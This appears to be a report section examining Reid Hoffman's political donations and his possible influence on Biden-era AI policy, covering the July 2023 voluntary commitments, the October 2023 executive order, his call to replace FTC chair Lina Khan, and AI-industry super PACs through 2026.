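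The NAIRR pilot outlasted the executive order that created it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" way to run the NAIRR, and the National Science Foundation then invited proposals for an operations centre. Other universities are competing for Washington's attention. Johns Hopkins and Princeton ran AI sessions for congressional staff in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). In August 2026, HAI's leaders asked for sustained research funding, as they had been doing for seven years.

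## Hoffman's donations and access in the Biden years

Hoffman has spent more on elections than on the Hoffman-Yee grants, which total $31.1 million. He and Yee spent $37 million supporting Democrats in the 2024 election cycle alone, according to Tashman and Rice (2025) of Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group that analyses federal filings.

### What he gave and to whom

The biggest cheques went to super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. According to USAFacts' *Who's funding the 2024 election?*, a candidate's own campaign could take only $3,300 per election from each donor in 2024. Tashman and Rice argue that campaigns and super PACs routinely flout the ban on coordination, so the separation may matter less in practice than in law.

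Gulf News put Hoffman's donations in the 2020 election cycle at $14 million, citing the Center for Responsive Politics, which compiles campaign finance filings. That included $2 million for the Senate Majority PAC, which backs Democrats in close Senate races, and $1 million each for Unite the Country and American Bridge 21st Century, which both supported Biden. Ballotpedia, citing the Federal Election Commission, puts the total at just over $8 million. One count may include gifts that the other misses, but neither source explains how it reached its total.

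In the 2024 cycle, Hoffman and Yee gave $10 million to Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Biden and then Kamala Harris, according to Burleigh's *Elon Musk is campaigning for Donald Trump but these are the billionaires* (2024). They also gave $6 million to the Republican Accountability PAC, which opposed Trump, and more than $2 million to the One for All Committee. Tashman and Rice estimate that over $22 million of the couple's money supported Harris. The Washington Examiner's *Meet Kamala Harris’s influential megadonors*, published before the election, counted at least $11.6 million. Tashman and Rice covered the whole cycle and traced money that committees passed to one another, which probably explains much of the gap.

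These sums made Hoffman one of the party's largest donors, but not the largest. Michael Bloomberg, the family of the hedge fund founder Jim Simons, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife each spent more than $50 million in the same cycle. Brice and Rapp (2024) found in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* that, among Silicon Valley's leaders, Hoffman and Moskovitz had each given Democrats over $55 million in the four years to September 2024.

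Federal totals also omit some of his giving. Cameron (2024) found in a state-level database that Hoffman had given Wisconsin's Democratic Party nearly $9 million since 2020. Non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors can also spend on elections, and the Washington Examiner reports that Hoffman helped start one.

Hoffman also raises money from other people. The Markup's *Big Tech’s Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) suggested that his biggest impact that year may have been as a "bundler", someone who collects donations from wealthy friends, and cited reporting that he had persuaded other billionaires to give millions. This could be worth more to a politician than his own cheque, because a campaign can take only a small sum from each donor.

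Hoffman's donations are poor evidence of what he wanted on AI. The largest recipients were general party groups or opponents of Trump. In 2022 he gave over $600,000 to support Mainstream Democrats PAC, which backed the congressmen Kurt Schrader and Henry Cuellar in their primaries. That suggests he preferred moderates, but it reveals little about his views on computer chips or safety tests.

### Meetings with Biden and his officials

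Hoffman served on the Defense Innovation Board during the Biden years. His most direct reported contact with Biden on AI came in San Francisco in late 2023. The Washington Free Beacon's *Tech Titan Reid Hoffman Praises Biden After Private Artificial Intelligence Talk* (2023) reports that Biden hosted him for a closed-door meeting on the subject. Hoffman then emailed "friends and allies" asking them to donate or hold fundraisers, and answered worries about Biden's age by writing that "some people reach their greatest achievements in their 80s or even their 90s".

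The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet hostile to Hoffman. It credits Puck News with the email but gives no source for the meeting, and neither the White House nor Hoffman's firm answered its questions. The meeting is plausible, given Hoffman's role as a fundraiser, but a single report is weak evidence for it. The article also misdates the trip on which it says the meeting took place. It says Biden saw the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on that trip in October, but they met near San Francisco on November 15, about two weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI.

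White House visitor logs give some idea of who came to see Biden in Washington, though they can't confirm a meeting in California. The Washington Examiner used the logs to report that the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg had visited dozens of times since December 2022 and that Alex Soros, son of the financier George Soros, was a frequent guest. Its profile of Hoffman in the same article mentions no visits. He may have visited less often than Katzenberg and Soros, or the reporter may not have looked for his name.

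### The July 2023 voluntary commitments

On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies made safety promises at the White House. Mustafa Suleyman represented Hoffman's start-up, Inflection. Hoffman had given more than $700,000 to Biden's campaign and its joint fundraising committee that April. The Washington Free Beacon's *White House To Showcase Democratic Megadonor Reid Hoffman’s AI Startup* suggested that his support for Democrats might explain why such a young company was there.

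The order of events suggests a simpler explanation, that Inflection was included in July because it had a product and a great deal of money to train its next models. In May, after Hoffman's donation, the White House invited the chief executives of four companies building the most advanced AI systems: OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic. Inflection was not there. If the donation had been enough to get it in, it should have worked then. Inflection launched its chatbot that month and had raised $1.3 billion by the July event. Amazon and Meta, also absent in May, joined in July too.

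Hoffman's name may still have helped. Officials had to decide which start-ups to include, and a company whose co-founder they already knew would have been easier to think of. But he had connections to the May meeting even without Inflection, since he was a Microsoft director and had left OpenAI's board only two months earlier.

There is also little to suggest that he shaped the promises themselves. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a POLITICO profile of White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, officials told the four chief executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document they might accept, which included a commitment to let outsiders test AI systems before release. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reported that former president Barack Obama helped prepare the ground for companies to sign.

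The commitments probably suited Hoffman, who later praised Biden's officials for working with the laboratories. They also suited an administration that wanted quick results and could not count on Congress to pass a law. Some critics called the commitments toothless, while officials said they were what was possible in a month. Inflection got a place beside companies many times its size in return for promises that no law obliged it to keep. Hoffman plainly had access through Inflection, but any influence on the text would have come through Suleyman or Inflection's staff. No draft or account of the talks shows what Suleyman or the staff asked for.

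### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 went much further than the commitments. It called for standards for new AI models, watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content, and work by agencies across the government. Hoffman's later praise for the order is weak evidence that he had a role in it, since people often praise policies they had no part in writing. His reported meeting with Biden came after the signing, so at most it could have affected how agencies carried out the order.

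He could have given officials his views earlier. Biden questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings before the order, according to Fortune (2023), which does not name Hoffman among them. Several people inside the government had much more regular opportunities to do so.

Reed led the work. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had asked him to develop the administration's AI strategy, and he chaired a White House meeting on AI scheduled three times a week. National security adviser Jake Sullivan, economic adviser Lael Brainard and science adviser Arati Prabhakar regularly attended. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Prabhakar brought a laptop to the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what the technology could do. Biden's cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings.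 On the Thursday before he issued the order, Biden spent 70 minutes going over it with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30. According to The Blaze, NBC News reported that Obama had advised Reed, Zients and Sullivan on the order.

Reed was an unlikely ally for a technology investor. He had spent years at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group critical of social media companies, and had called for the repeal of the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. In the spring of 2023 he met Tristan Harris and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, who warned him that AI would soon be able to clone voices and find holes in computer code. Reed said the meeting hardened his view that generative AI would shake American life. This is better evidence of influence than any available for Hoffman, because Reed himself described the effect,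 though the meeting strengthened a view he already held.

The research organisation RAND's route into Biden's AI policy also has a link to a wealthy technology investor, Moskovitz. Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He recruited Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Moskovitz and his wife, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) set out these links using government records.

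According to the article, such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He is best known for helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, not for the 2023 order, and Matheny had left the White House 16 months before Biden signed it. The records are therefore better evidence of who staffed Biden's AI policy than of what RAND contributed to the order.

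Still, Moskovitz's money is easier to connect to the White House than Hoffman's. Moskovitz's foundation funded the centre where two of Biden's AI advisers had worked. Hoffman's known gift to HAI pays for professors' research, and none of the officials who led work on the order appears to have depended on it. Hoffman's approval of the order is easy to explain even if he had no role in it, because it called for safety measures from large developers that he had long favoured and left those developers free to keep building.

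### Lina Khan and competition policy

Hoffman's clearest request to a Democratic leader was about competition, not AI safety. In late July 2024, days after Biden withdrew from the presidential race, Hoffman told CNN that Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. Khan had taken a hard line on mergers and the largest technology companies. "Antitrust is fine…Waging war is not," he said, according to Egan, in *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris*.

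Hoffman was asking for the removal of an official whose agency, the FTC, was reportedly examining his own business. In June 2024, a person familiar with the matter told CNN that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The agency had earlier tried and failed to block Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard while Hoffman was a Microsoft director.

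CNN reported that Hoffman had given $7 million to Future Forward, an outside group. The Washington Examiner reported $10 million, with $6 million in March 2024, his largest single political donation up to then, and another $4 million across April and June. By either account, he gave all of it while Biden was still the candidate. A widely shared post, reproduced by Common Dreams, said Hoffman had given $7 million "to the Harris campaign" and then demanded that she fire Khan, but the campaign could not legally have accepted such a sum. The timing makes an explicit bargain with Harris over those gifts unlikely, but she was still under pressure because she needed donors like Hoffman to keep giving, and he told CNN that he was "redoubling" his efforts.

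Progressives criticized both Hoffman and his request. Senator Bernie Sanders condemned "the arrogance of Mr. Hoffman" and said that "Billionaires should not be telling candidates who to be keeping on or not". Senator Elizabeth Warren said Khan had done an excellent job and should stay. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused Hoffman of trying to divide the coalition that Harris needed. Khan also had support on the right from JD Vance, Trump's running mate, who had praised her in February. Hoffman said he found Vance's praise "entertaining".

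Hoffman told CNN that he "certainly" had not pushed Harris directly to replace Khan. A campaign aide said that there had been no policy discussions about replacing Khan, but that Harris had been the presumptive nominee for only three days. Tashman and Rice note that Harris never publicly agreed to Hoffman's request and never promised to keep Khan either. They read his campaign against Khan as a sign of what he really wanted from the party, but that reading is too simple. He also told CNN that a difference of two or three points in corporate taxes mattered far less to business than stability and the rule of law, and he supported Harris even though she might have kept Khan.

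Harris may have stayed silent to avoid offending Hoffman, or because candidates usually don't discuss appointments before an election. She lost in November and never had to decide whether to keep Khan. Biden could have named another chair at any time, but Khan kept the post until his administration ended in January 2025.

Hoffman's wishes are better documented on this decision than on the other two, and he did not get what he asked for. Reed, the official who had led Biden's AI policy, was on Khan's side. He had helped her get her job and kept a mug on his desk with her name and the names of two other antitrust advocates on it.

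### Democratic AI politics after Biden

At a conference in Washington in April 2025, Hoffman was still defending the rescinded executive order, although the White House that had issued it could no longer do him favours. Asked about David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, he said that complaints about "woke AI" were "detrimental to American success" and that bioterrorism and cybercrime deserved more attention, according to Semafor's *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says* (2025).

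By 2026, AI companies and their backers had their own political committees. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Leading the Future's rival, Public First, which says it wants tighter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on that year's primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate in New York. House Democrats had also set up a five-member commission to draft the party's plans for AI. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that its members had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. No known filing or report ties Hoffman to either super PAC network or to the commission, although he was an early investor in OpenAI.

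Hoffman continued to give to Democrats. In *Money usually wins elections*, Lake (2026) still counted him among the party's most reliable major donors. In June 2026 he gave $10 million to Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He had given the group $1.5 million earlier in the year, and his donations made up more than half of the nearly $22 million it had raised. Talarico campaigned on banning super PACs and taxing billionaires. His spokesman said the campaign had no control over who gave to the group, and Talarico had said that he would not "unilaterally disarm" while Republicans used the same rules.
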